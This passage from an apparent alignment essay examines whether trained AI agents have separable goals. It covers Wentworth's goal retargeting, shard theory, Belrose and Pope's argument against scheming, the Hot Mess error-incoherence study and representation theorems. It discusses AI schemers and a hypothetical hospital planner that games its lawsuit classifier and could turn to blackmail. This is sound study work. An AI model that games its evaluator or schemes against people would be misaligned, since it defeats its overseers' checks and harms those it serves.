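With the target in the bottom right corner, the estimate from the start is 3 steps. The real distance is 7, because the agent has to go up to the gap and back down. The estimate can be too low but never too high, since removing walls can't make a route longer. If someone then moves the target to the top left corner, the scores of the agent's two possible first moves change as follows:

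| First move | Target in bottom right | Target in top left |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Up | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A* tries right first for the old target and up first for the new one. The same formula gives an estimate for any target, so nobody had to design a new heuristic. Wentworth thinks this is typical, and that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a person with very little free time to find an open slot in the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

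The maze shows that a reusable heuristic is possible, but it is an easy case. A heuristic built only for reaching the bottom right corner could account for the gap and save the agent from exploring dead ends. The formula also works only when the goal is to reach a place, and Wentworth notes that distance is little help in moderating online debates. His argument therefore requires networks to learn a general method of relaxing problems. Leon Lang objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because something has to determine which constraints to drop. Still, the example persuaded Vendrov, who said he now thought internal algorithms like A* were substantially more likely, despite the computation they require.

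### What sets the target

Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. One consists entirely of a search for a single built-in goal. The search would never need to work for any other goal, so Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that one. The other system has a search subroutine that receives its subgoals from another part of the system. In that case the important thing to align is the part that formulates the subgoals, and retargeting the subroutine might not affect it.

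Wentworth said he meant roughly the system with a subroutine, but that he expected much of the subgoal setting to happen inside the search. Shah asked whether someone who fully understood an adult human's brain, and could edit it, could retarget that person in this way. Shah expected that they could not. Wentworth expected that they could, though the result would pursue its one target far more single-mindedly than any normal person does.

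This left Shah more confused about the proposal. Some part of such a system determines from moment to moment what to search for, and he asked whether engineers were supposed to replace that part with a fixed goal. If they could do so without crippling the system, he asked, why hadn't training already put in a fixed concept of reward?

Wentworth replied that a good search calls itself to solve smaller problems. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. If engineers gave every call the same target, the planner could no longer break a journey into stages. They should change the target of only the outermost call, for example by replacing Seattle with Denver, and let the planner pick its own stops. This explains how a system could keep changing its subgoals and still store its final goal in a single place. It doesn't really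 answer the question about reward, and it doesn't show that training would make that place easy to find or rewrite.

Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He said he hadn't been thinking about recursion, and that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply to a search that used it. He still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to what they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role. Wentworth granted that most people mostly act on stored answers and make little use of general search. He also agreed that specifying the right problem would be the major part of the work.

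Another reason Shah preferred more complicated proposals is that they can make use of poor tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one might point to evidence that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands how either system works overall. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because it requires engineers to find both the search and the concept.

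### The Stockfish objection

Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued that the best algorithms for any one goal can't be retargeted in general. The example was Stockfish, a very strong chess program. It combines a tree search, which could in principle look for anything, with specialised knowledge about winning. Suppose somebody told it to maximise its pawns instead. (A player starts with eight and can never gain any, so the goal has to be something like keeping as many as possible.)

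With a different goal, Stockfish could still apply the rules and search many moves ahead, but it would lose much of its skill. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to estimate how good a position is and work back from there. Stockfish's documentation ties these estimates to the probability of winning, with a score of 1.0 meaning a 50% chance, so they would be a poor guide to how many pawns will survive. Its endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces left, would be a poor guide too, and somebody would probably have to recompute them from scratch.

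This is the same problem that stored values had at the fork, but here the system plans. It also poses a difficulty for the case for search, because chess was one of Hubinger and colleagues' main examples of a task that favours search. The commenter thought that specialised heuristics multiply a system's speed rather than just adding to it, and that a system would need a separate learning process to get equally good heuristics for a new goal. An AI system with a good concept of human values might therefore still be bad at predicting how its actions would affect those values in the long run.

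Wentworth's defenders replied that Stockfish is a narrow system, and that most of the danger comes from general ones. They argued that a system that can handle unfamiliar tasks can't depend entirely on heuristics tuned to one goal, so it should be much easier to retarget than a chess program. Thane Ruthenis had made a related point in reply to the follow-up, arguing that agents in the real world often meet situations for which they couldn't have memorised answers, and that if failure is fatal, only those that can solve new problems survive.

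The commenter answered that generality doesn't make a system equally good at everything. People are general, but they find it easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. One of the defenders agreed that a retargeted system might pursue human values inefficiently, but thought it would do well enough if people could retarget all the most capable systems. The commenter expected even moderate competition to favour systems that nobody had retargeted.

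Someone else thought that finding the search would be valuable even if retargeting failed. Engineers who could see what a network was searching for could restart training with different settings until a new network learned the target they wanted. This would be expensive, but that network would develop its heuristics and its goal together.

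## The view that agents are bundles of context-dependent heuristics

Shah expected trained systems to rely mainly on what they had learned about familiar tasks, with search playing a smaller part. Some researchers go further. They think an agent's motivation itself consists of many learned pieces, each active in certain situations, and that nothing inside the agent ranks all outcomes by a single standard.

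### Shard theory

The best-known version is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. A person decides to spend time with a friend, tells a joke and sees the friend smile. The brain's reward system then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to meet. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour plans that involve friends. Pope and Turner call this tendency a shard, meaning a contextual influence on decisions that past rewards reinforced.

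Something similar could happen in a network. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts the weights $\theta$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s),$$

where $R$ is the reward the agent received, $b$ is roughly what it could have expected, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward affects only the size and sign of the change. The network doesn't need to receive it as an input or represent it at all. This is the main idea of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, part of a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), *Shard Theory*. If an agent gets a reward whenever it reaches a red door, training strengthens whatever computation took it there, which might be a tendency to approach red things. An agent could still come to want reward, but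 only if training happened to strengthen computations that aim at it.

Shards needn't be simple reflexes. The agent can have a world model and make plans, and its shards "bid" on those plans, which means that each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. The theory doesn't depend on a particular formula, but a weighted sum is a simple way to picture it:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \sum_i a_i(\text{context})\, b_i(\text{plan}),$$

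where $a_i$ is how active shard $i$ is and $b_i$ is how strongly it favours the plan.

A hypothetical household robot has one shard for tidying and another for company. The tidying shard bids 10 for going to the kitchen, where there are dirty cups, and the company shard bids 8 for going to the sitting room, where somebody is reading. The tidying shard's activity is 1 when the cups are in sight and 0.2 when they aren't. The company shard's activity stays at 0.5.

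| | Score for kitchen | Score for sitting room |
|---|---|---|
| Cups in sight | 10 | 4 |
| Cups out of sight | 2 | 4 |

In both cases, the robot knows about the cups and expects the same results from each plan, but it chooses a different plan each time. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would choose the same plan both times.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory*, shards in a large network could be intelligent enough that we can model them as negotiating with each other. It suggests this might explain why people act against their own better judgement and why moral reflection can change their values. But a shard that can negotiate presumably has something like a goal and some beliefs of its own, so the question of whether goals and beliefs are separable arises again within each shard.

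### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024) favour a more sweeping view, goal reductionism, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. On this view, an AI system learns a collection of contextual heuristics, and people may or may not find it useful to sum up the resulting behaviour by naming a goal. A self-aware system might even assign goals to itself, but its behaviour would still come before those goals. They mainly target the argument that advanced AI systems will probably scheme against people, which they think relies on goal realism, the view that an agent's goal is a fundamental fact that explains its behaviour.

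One of Belrose and Pope's arguments is that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. Philosophers usually take this kind of dependence as a sign that behaviour is the more basic level. Belrose and Pope admit that the argument isn't airtight, and it seems weak. A network's behaviour across possible situations also can't change unless its weights change, so by the same reasoning the mechanism is more basic than the behaviour, and a goal could be part of the mechanism. Wentworth made the related point in reply that someone who wants to reduce goals to something simpler can reduce them to internal machinery instead of behaviour.

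Belrose and Pope's discussion of frogs is more persuasive. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the black dots around it are flies, both aims produce the same snaps, and natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, and conclude that the frog has no goal that precise. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same applies to training AI systems.

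This works as long as situations stay familiar. The agent that learned to reach red doors still has to act in a maze with a blue door, whether or not there is a fact about what it wanted. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

### The cost of keeping every goal available

Belrose and Pope also borrow an argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge describes a fully factored agent, which would keep working if its world model, planner or reward function were swapped for another. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Millidge accepts that people could design an intelligent system for any goal. But he doubts that a system should be able to switch between arbitrary goals while running,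 because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it needed that information after switching.

The robot in the room with four boxes illustrates how much less information a specialised agent needs. The network needs about 4.6 bits to tell apart the 24 ways of filling the boxes. If every note asks for apples, it needs only 2 bits, enough to identify one box out of four. With 100 items in 100 boxes, the figures are about 525 bits and 7. A specialised agent can also use any regularities in its task, and it doesn't have to plan afresh. Some agents specialise even further. Millidge's example is early deep Q-learning, in which the network learned about the world only as it affected one reward.

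Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off, and that people and neural networks both fall somewhere along it, with some separation between their parts. How much separation is best depends on the tasks. If the notes ask for all 100 items, the network has to keep track of every box anyway, so handling the extra goals takes very little additional work. One commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggested that large models trained on broad data are already in roughly this position, since they are good at pursuing any goal that a person might plausibly have. The argument that separation takes extra resources is therefore stronger against a network that could pursue any goal at all than against one that could pursue any goal people are likely to give it.

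Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. Wentworth replies that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they ended up very modular. Belrose and Pope's argument therefore gives engineers a good reason not to build in a goal slot, but it doesn't show that training won't produce one.

### The hospital planner

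Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network contains a search and an explicit objective, we may learn little about what the system does from its objective. They imagine a planner for a hospital. It prompts a language model for $N$ possible plans for an operation, runs each through a classifier trained to estimate the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

With a small $N$, this system can only choose among the sort of plans that the language model usually writes, even though it would be natural to describe the system as wanting to avoid lawsuits. With a very large $N$, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to choose plans to blackmail the hospital's managers or hack the server that runs the classifier. The classifier learned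 from past medical plans, so it would give its most extreme scores to plans that exaggerate the features of safe ones.

Some invented numbers show how the behaviour depends on $N$. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the language model's plans are ordinary operations, which the classifier rates at a 2% risk, and the other one is the cleaning plan, which it rates at 0.5%. The planner picks the cleaning plan whenever it appears, which has a probability of

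$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

That is about 1% with 10 plans, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. The objective is the same in each case, so it can't explain the behaviour by itself. This supports Belrose and Pope, and it is also what Shah meant when he said that most of a system's skill might lie in choosing which plans to propose.

But as $N$ grows, the objective explains more of the behaviour. The language model rarely generates a plan to clean an empty room all day, but the planner ends up choosing one because it is very good at finding plans that its classifier rewards. If the hospital replaced the classifier with one that estimated the length of an operation, the same planner would start picking plans that looked quick, while the language model's proposals would stay the same. The classifier is therefore a good example of a separable objective, though not the objective its name suggests.

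A better evaluator would also change the result. If it predicted that untreated patients would sue, it would reject the cleaning plan. If it accurately predicted the consequences of every plan, a large enough search would find the plan that really minimised lawsuits, which could involve blackmail if the language model ever generated that option and it would work. So the example shows that a search with a weak evaluator pursues its supposed goal badly, but not that inner objectives are irrelevant.

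Belrose and Pope's case then depends on whether evaluators that form during training will be weak in this way. This seems plausible for an evaluator that judges a description of a plan by its resemblance to past ones, but less plausible for an agent that uses a good world model to predict what a plan would do and then scores the outcome. Belrose and Pope accept that a real inner optimizer wouldn't simply sample $N$ plans at random, but they think its other parts would move behaviour even further from the evaluator's scores. A better search method could also bring behaviour closer to those scores.

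### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the disagreement as a matter of degree. He describes a clean agent as one with a goal slot and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy agent, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are final goals, which are means and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith puts people somewhere between the two.

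He notes, as Wentworth did, that people can handle completely new tasks, which favours a clean engine. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and may then take one without deciding to. People also follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without working out whether honesty serves their aims that day. Heuristics can also beat reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail badly in cryptocurrency.

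Carlsmith compares two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing every task on the farm as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler when he pushes animals into cages, and horror and disgust will distract him.

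If Bob were a clean agent, he would work out that doing the job well brings in money for animals and then do it as well as Fred. He can't, because his compassion also affects what he notices and how he moves. Replacing his goal would therefore change his competence, so he fails the test for separability. Carlsmith points out that AI systems may not be like this, and that many people are good at jobs they do only as a means to something else, such as spies who can work effectively for governments they despise. Bob's example shows that values and skills can be mixed together, but not how often they are.

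Messy agents aren't necessarily safe. People are fairly messy, and they still seek power. But if goals and skills are mixed together, one small adjustment in training can't give a capable system a new goal that it immediately pursues skillfully. Training would also have to change many heuristics, tastes and habits of attention. This affects how likely training is to produce a schemer.

### Heuristics that plan

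The best reply to all this is that people want AI systems to do a very wide range of things. A trader who had to work in a different market every day would soon find the ability to reason more useful than instincts about bonds. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point about search, and Carlsmith himself thinks it is among the strongest reasons to expect explicit reasoning.

A bundle of heuristics can include the rule "when the situation is new, make a plan". An agent with that rule would act from habit in familiar situations and search in unfamiliar ones, as moderately trained rats seem to. Shard theory is compatible with this, since its shards already bid on plans. Wentworth and shard theorists still disagree about what the search aims at. Wentworth thinks the target of the outermost search is a part that engineers could find and replace. On the shard view, the target depends on which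 shards are active when the search begins, so engineers who replaced it might later find a different one.

Wentworth also relied on the compression argument. Belrose answered that nobody had defined search precisely enough to say whether it would save space in a network. Wentworth agreed that the argument couldn't yet be made formal, and he doubted that an internal general-purpose search would save space in current networks. He thought goal reductionism was probably mostly right about language models, though wrong about people. He expected most of the danger to come from future systems with designs that differ in important ways.

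### The Hot Mess study

If agents are bundles of heuristics, one might expect their mistakes to look disorganised rather than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave language models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and near 1 when almost all of its error comes from inconsistency.

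Suppose three models each answer a question with four options 30 times, and A is correct. Treating each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and using squared distances, gives these results:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 30 times | 2.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| A 15 times; B, C and D 5 times each | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.97 |

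The most accurate model gets the highest score for incoherence, because the measure describes the make-up of the errors and not how many there are. (For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version, and they report that the squared one behaves similarly.)

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about the models' own attitudes to safety. They generally sampled at least 30 answers per question. The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

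Model size had no such uniform effect. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but a system acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again.

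In an experiment directly relevant to mesa-optimizers, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The networks always chose their most likely next symbol, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from random choices.

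RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the study's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a superhuman model with tiny, slightly variable errors could count as very incoherent. He also argued that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, which is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. A co-author of the study replied that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

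A commenter added that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player has to be unpredictable. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts, and suggests that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, whatever model produces it. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single score combines failures with different causes, which need different remedies.

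One commenter defended the measure by arguing that a capable planner with a fixed wrong goal should fail consistently, so high variance is some evidence against such a planner. This seems right, but high variance is weak evidence for a bundle of heuristics. The model-free agent at the fork has only stored habits, yet its first mistakes after the payoff changes are all the same, so they count as bias. A planner that samples a few possible futures at random could make a different mistake on each run. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They still regard consistent pursuit of a badly chosen training goal as a serious risk.

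### Where the two views make different predictions

Tests that change the context or the goal are more informative. If the heuristics view is right, irrelevant cues should affect what an agent pursues. Suppose the robot with the numbered boxes has a note asking for coffee, and researchers put bread beside its path. A robot with a reusable search would ignore the bread, since the request and the coffee's location haven't changed. A robot with a bread shard might sometimes stop for it, especially if training had often rewarded it for fetching bread.

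The heuristics view also predicts that edits will have more local effects. Changing one shard should redirect the agent only where that shard is active, whereas changing the target of a single search should redirect it everywhere. Researchers have looked for such local effects in a maze-solving network. The two views differ less over whether a redirected agent would lose skill. Both allow for some loss, as the Stockfish example showed, but the heuristics view predicts a greater loss when the new goal is unlike any the agent pursued in training.

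The heuristics view risks explaining too much, because a long enough list of contextual influences can fit any behaviour after the fact. It makes predictions only if researchers identify the influences first, as they have begun to do with the heuristics that language models use for arithmetic.

Both views can explain the result of a well-known experiment. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. It might have learned a habit of moving right, or it might have been planning how to reach the right-hand end. It would help to test the agent on a level where the only way to that end begins with a detour to the left, unlike anything in training. A planner would take the detour, while an agent with only the habit would get stuck against the wall.

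## The view that beliefs and desires are assigned by the observer

On a third view, an agent's beliefs and desires are whichever ones would let an observer predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. His observer assumes the agent is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If the predictions keep coming true, Dennett sees no further question about whether the agent really has those beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, regardless of what happens in a bear's brain.

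On this view, observers can't assign whatever beliefs and desires they like, because some assignments predict behavior badly. But very different assignments can predict it equally well, as Rajcic and Søgaard pointed out about the mouse and the cheese. Decision theory has exact versions of this problem.

### What a representation theorem proves

Representation theorems derive probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. They usually also establish how much the functions that fit those preferences can differ. In the best-known theorem, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the probabilities are unique and the utilities can differ only in their zero point and unit.

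The theorem shows only that an agent whose choices satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent might calculate expected utilities, follow habits that happen to satisfy the axioms, or look up each choice in an enormous table. The axioms are also demanding, since the agent has to be able to compare any two acts, including ones that nobody could ever offer.

Savage gets probabilities from choices by comparing bets. If a person prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it stays dry, they presumably think rain is more likely. Comparing rain with events such as runs of coin tosses then gives a number for its probability. But this works only if £10 is worth as much to the person on a wet day as on a dry one.

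### The umbrella

Suppose a person prefers taking an umbrella to leaving it at home. Here are two descriptions of that person:

| | Utility in rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of rain 50%** | | | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Chance of rain 80%** | | | |
| Umbrella | 3.75 | 10 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The second description raises the probability of rain and shrinks the utilities in rain to compensate, then does the reverse for dry weather. The same trick works for any number of states $s$ and any act that leads to outcome $x_s$ in each:

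$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right].$$

The new probabilities $p'$ can be anything, as long as they are above zero wherever the old ones are.

Savage excludes such rescaling by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. This rules out the second description, where £10 is worth 0.625 units in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, and leaves the first, where it is worth 1 unit in any weather. But the person's bets don't justify choosing the first, because on both descriptions the person is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. Savage's axioms ensure that the person ranks outcomes in the same order in every state, which is weaker than valuing each outcome by the same amount in every state.

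The economists Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler objected that utility often depends on the state. A disabling accident, for example, may make money much more or much less valuable to the person who insured against it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, add that the "unique" probability depends on which outcomes are assumed to have the same value in every state. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and a person is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same value in both states, each state has a probability of 1/2. But the person is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. If a yen has the same value in both states, and the value of small sums is proportional to their size, the first state has a probability of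 2/3.

More evidence can help distinguish the two descriptions of the umbrella owner. Karni and Schmeidler proposed asking what people would prefer if the probabilities were given. Taking the umbrella is better above a 40% chance of rain on the first description and above about 73% on the second, so the owner's choice given a trustworthy forecast of 50% would show which one fits. Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs, since what they would pay to prevent rain is evidence of how much they dislike it. The forecast test still requires assuming that the person believes the forecast.

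### Jeffrey and Bolker

In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, probabilities and values belong to the same things. These are events, including the agent's own acts. The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. For two events that can't both happen,

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

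An observer can then replace $P$ and $V$ with

$$P' = P(cV + d), \qquad V' = \frac{aV + b}{cV + d}$$

without changing any preference. This requires that $ad - bc$ is positive, that $cV + d$ is positive for every possible event, and that $cV + d = 1$ for the event that is certain, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Under these conditions $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does, which keeps the ranking. The averaging rule survives too, because $P'$ and $P'V'$ add up across separate events just as $P$ and $PV$ do.

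Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and values rain at −1 and dry weather at 1. With $a = d = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, the probability of dry weather becomes $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ and its value becomes $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. Rain now has a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2. The person now expects dry weather and dislikes rain more strongly, but the average value is still 0.

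The range of possible probabilities narrows when more extreme events are included. With only these two values, $c$ can be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of dry weather can be almost anything. If the possibilities also include a flood worth −10 and a windfall worth 10, $c$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability stays between 0.45 and 0.55. The probability is unique only if values have no limit in either direction.

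Abram Demski, an AI researcher, represents each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal component is the event's probability and its vertical component is the probability times the event's value, so its slope is the event's value. A suitable rotation of all the arrows preserves all the preferences. In his example, a traveller doesn't know which of two worlds they are in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. If all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25.

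After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left is still better, at about 0.97 to 0.29. But the traveller now gives Left World a probability of 25% if they go left and 69% if they go right, as if choosing a path were evidence about where the city is. One commenter couldn't see how such a correlation could arise. Demski agreed that it was peculiar but thought it followed from the axioms. The correlation also depends on giving probabilities to one's own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them.

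Demski also uses Jeffrey's theory to question whether an agent needs a utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he imagines an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program could score a world in which the agent never presses the button, because it would have to check infinitely many days. But the agent can estimate whether it will ever press the button and revise that estimate daily. A reviewer answered that the proposal doesn't explain how an agent forms its concepts of events or revises their values. Still, an agent like this would have estimates of how good various events are that were not derived from a ranking of complete outcomes, so researchers who looked inside it for a separate objective might find only those estimates.

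### Whether preferences reveal beliefs

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that observers don't even have to describe a coherent agent as having probabilities. They can give it a degree of belief $b(E) = 9p(E) + 1$, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, and a different rule for choosing:

$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_E \left[b(E)\,u(f(E)) - u(f(E))\right].$$

Under the first description of the umbrella owner, $b$ is 5.5 for both rain and dry weather. Taking the umbrella scores $(33 - 6) + (22 - 4) = 45$, and leaving it behind scores $44 - 8 = 36$. Each score is nine times the action's expected utility, so choosing by score always gives the same choice as choosing by expected utility.

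This looks more like a change of scale, such as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius, than a different set of beliefs. The two descriptions of the umbrella owner do differ in belief, since the owner thinks rain is more likely than not in only one of them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent. If that's right, there can be a fact about which representation is true of an agent even when the agent's preferences don't settle it.

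Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that representation theorems can neither establish what beliefs and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility. The theorems also don't apply when people's preferences break the axioms, as they often do. And the theorems start from preferences, which may not be the same as behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices. On that view, an observer who has only the choices must infer the preferences before applying the theorems.

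### Three planners for one policy

Values can also be hard to separate from planning, even if nobody doubts what the agent believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. They suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask which combinations of planner and reward would produce that policy. Three always do:

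| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A more sensible description can also be reversed. If a person pursues $R$ with certain skills and biases, a planner with the same skills and biases that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives will behave identically when given $-R$. A machine that inferred $-R$ and tried to help would work against everything the person wanted.

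Scientists usually choose the simplest of rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward in any correct pair yields the policy, so the pair's shortest program can't be much shorter than the policy's. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so its shortest program can't be much longer either. If the shortest program for the policy has a million bits, these pairs might need a few hundred more. A sensible description also has to specify the person's biases. For example, an experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to specify the size of this effect for every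 person and every product.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result for the simple pairs, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible descriptions are much longer, and give qualitative arguments for this. They don't need the conjecture for $R$ and $-R$, because adding two minus signs barely changes the length. So even an observer who applies a preference for simplicity perfectly can't determine which of those two the person wants.

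### Varied environments, assumptions and internal evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much varied environments can help to identify those rewards if the agent always acts optimally. An agent that turns left at the fork shows only that left is at least as good as right. Suppose instead that there are three destinations, with rewards of 0, 4 and 10, and that an experimenter knows only their order. The experimenter can let the agent choose between the middle destination for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best is 50%, but not when it is 25% or 37.5%. If the worst reward is set to 0 and the best to 1, the middle reward must therefore lie between 0.375 and 0.5. Each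 further choice can halve the range.

Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can choose how actions move an agent between states, observing the agent in a fairly small number of environments is enough to determine its rewards as precisely as behaviour can. The zero point and unit remain arbitrary, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can rule out that the agent gets the same reward everywhere, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

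But this depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is optimal. An agent that has reward $-R$ and minimizes it makes the same choices in every environment as a rational agent with reward $R$, so no number of gambles will distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible goal. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. For example, if somebody forgets their umbrella every day, an algorithm that relies on this assumption might infer that they like getting wet.

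Researchers can also look for evidence inside a neural network. If they patch in a different reward estimate, a planner should respond sensibly, whereas a network that follows a fixed policy whatever the reward shouldn't. This test could eliminate the third pair in the table, and perhaps the first two, if the network represents distant outcomes instead of just scoring its own actions. Such evidence is a serious reply to the view that the observer assigns beliefs and desires, because it could give researchers good grounds for choosing between descriptions that fit all the behaviour. But more than one description can fit the internal evidence too, as many algorithms did for the XOR networks.

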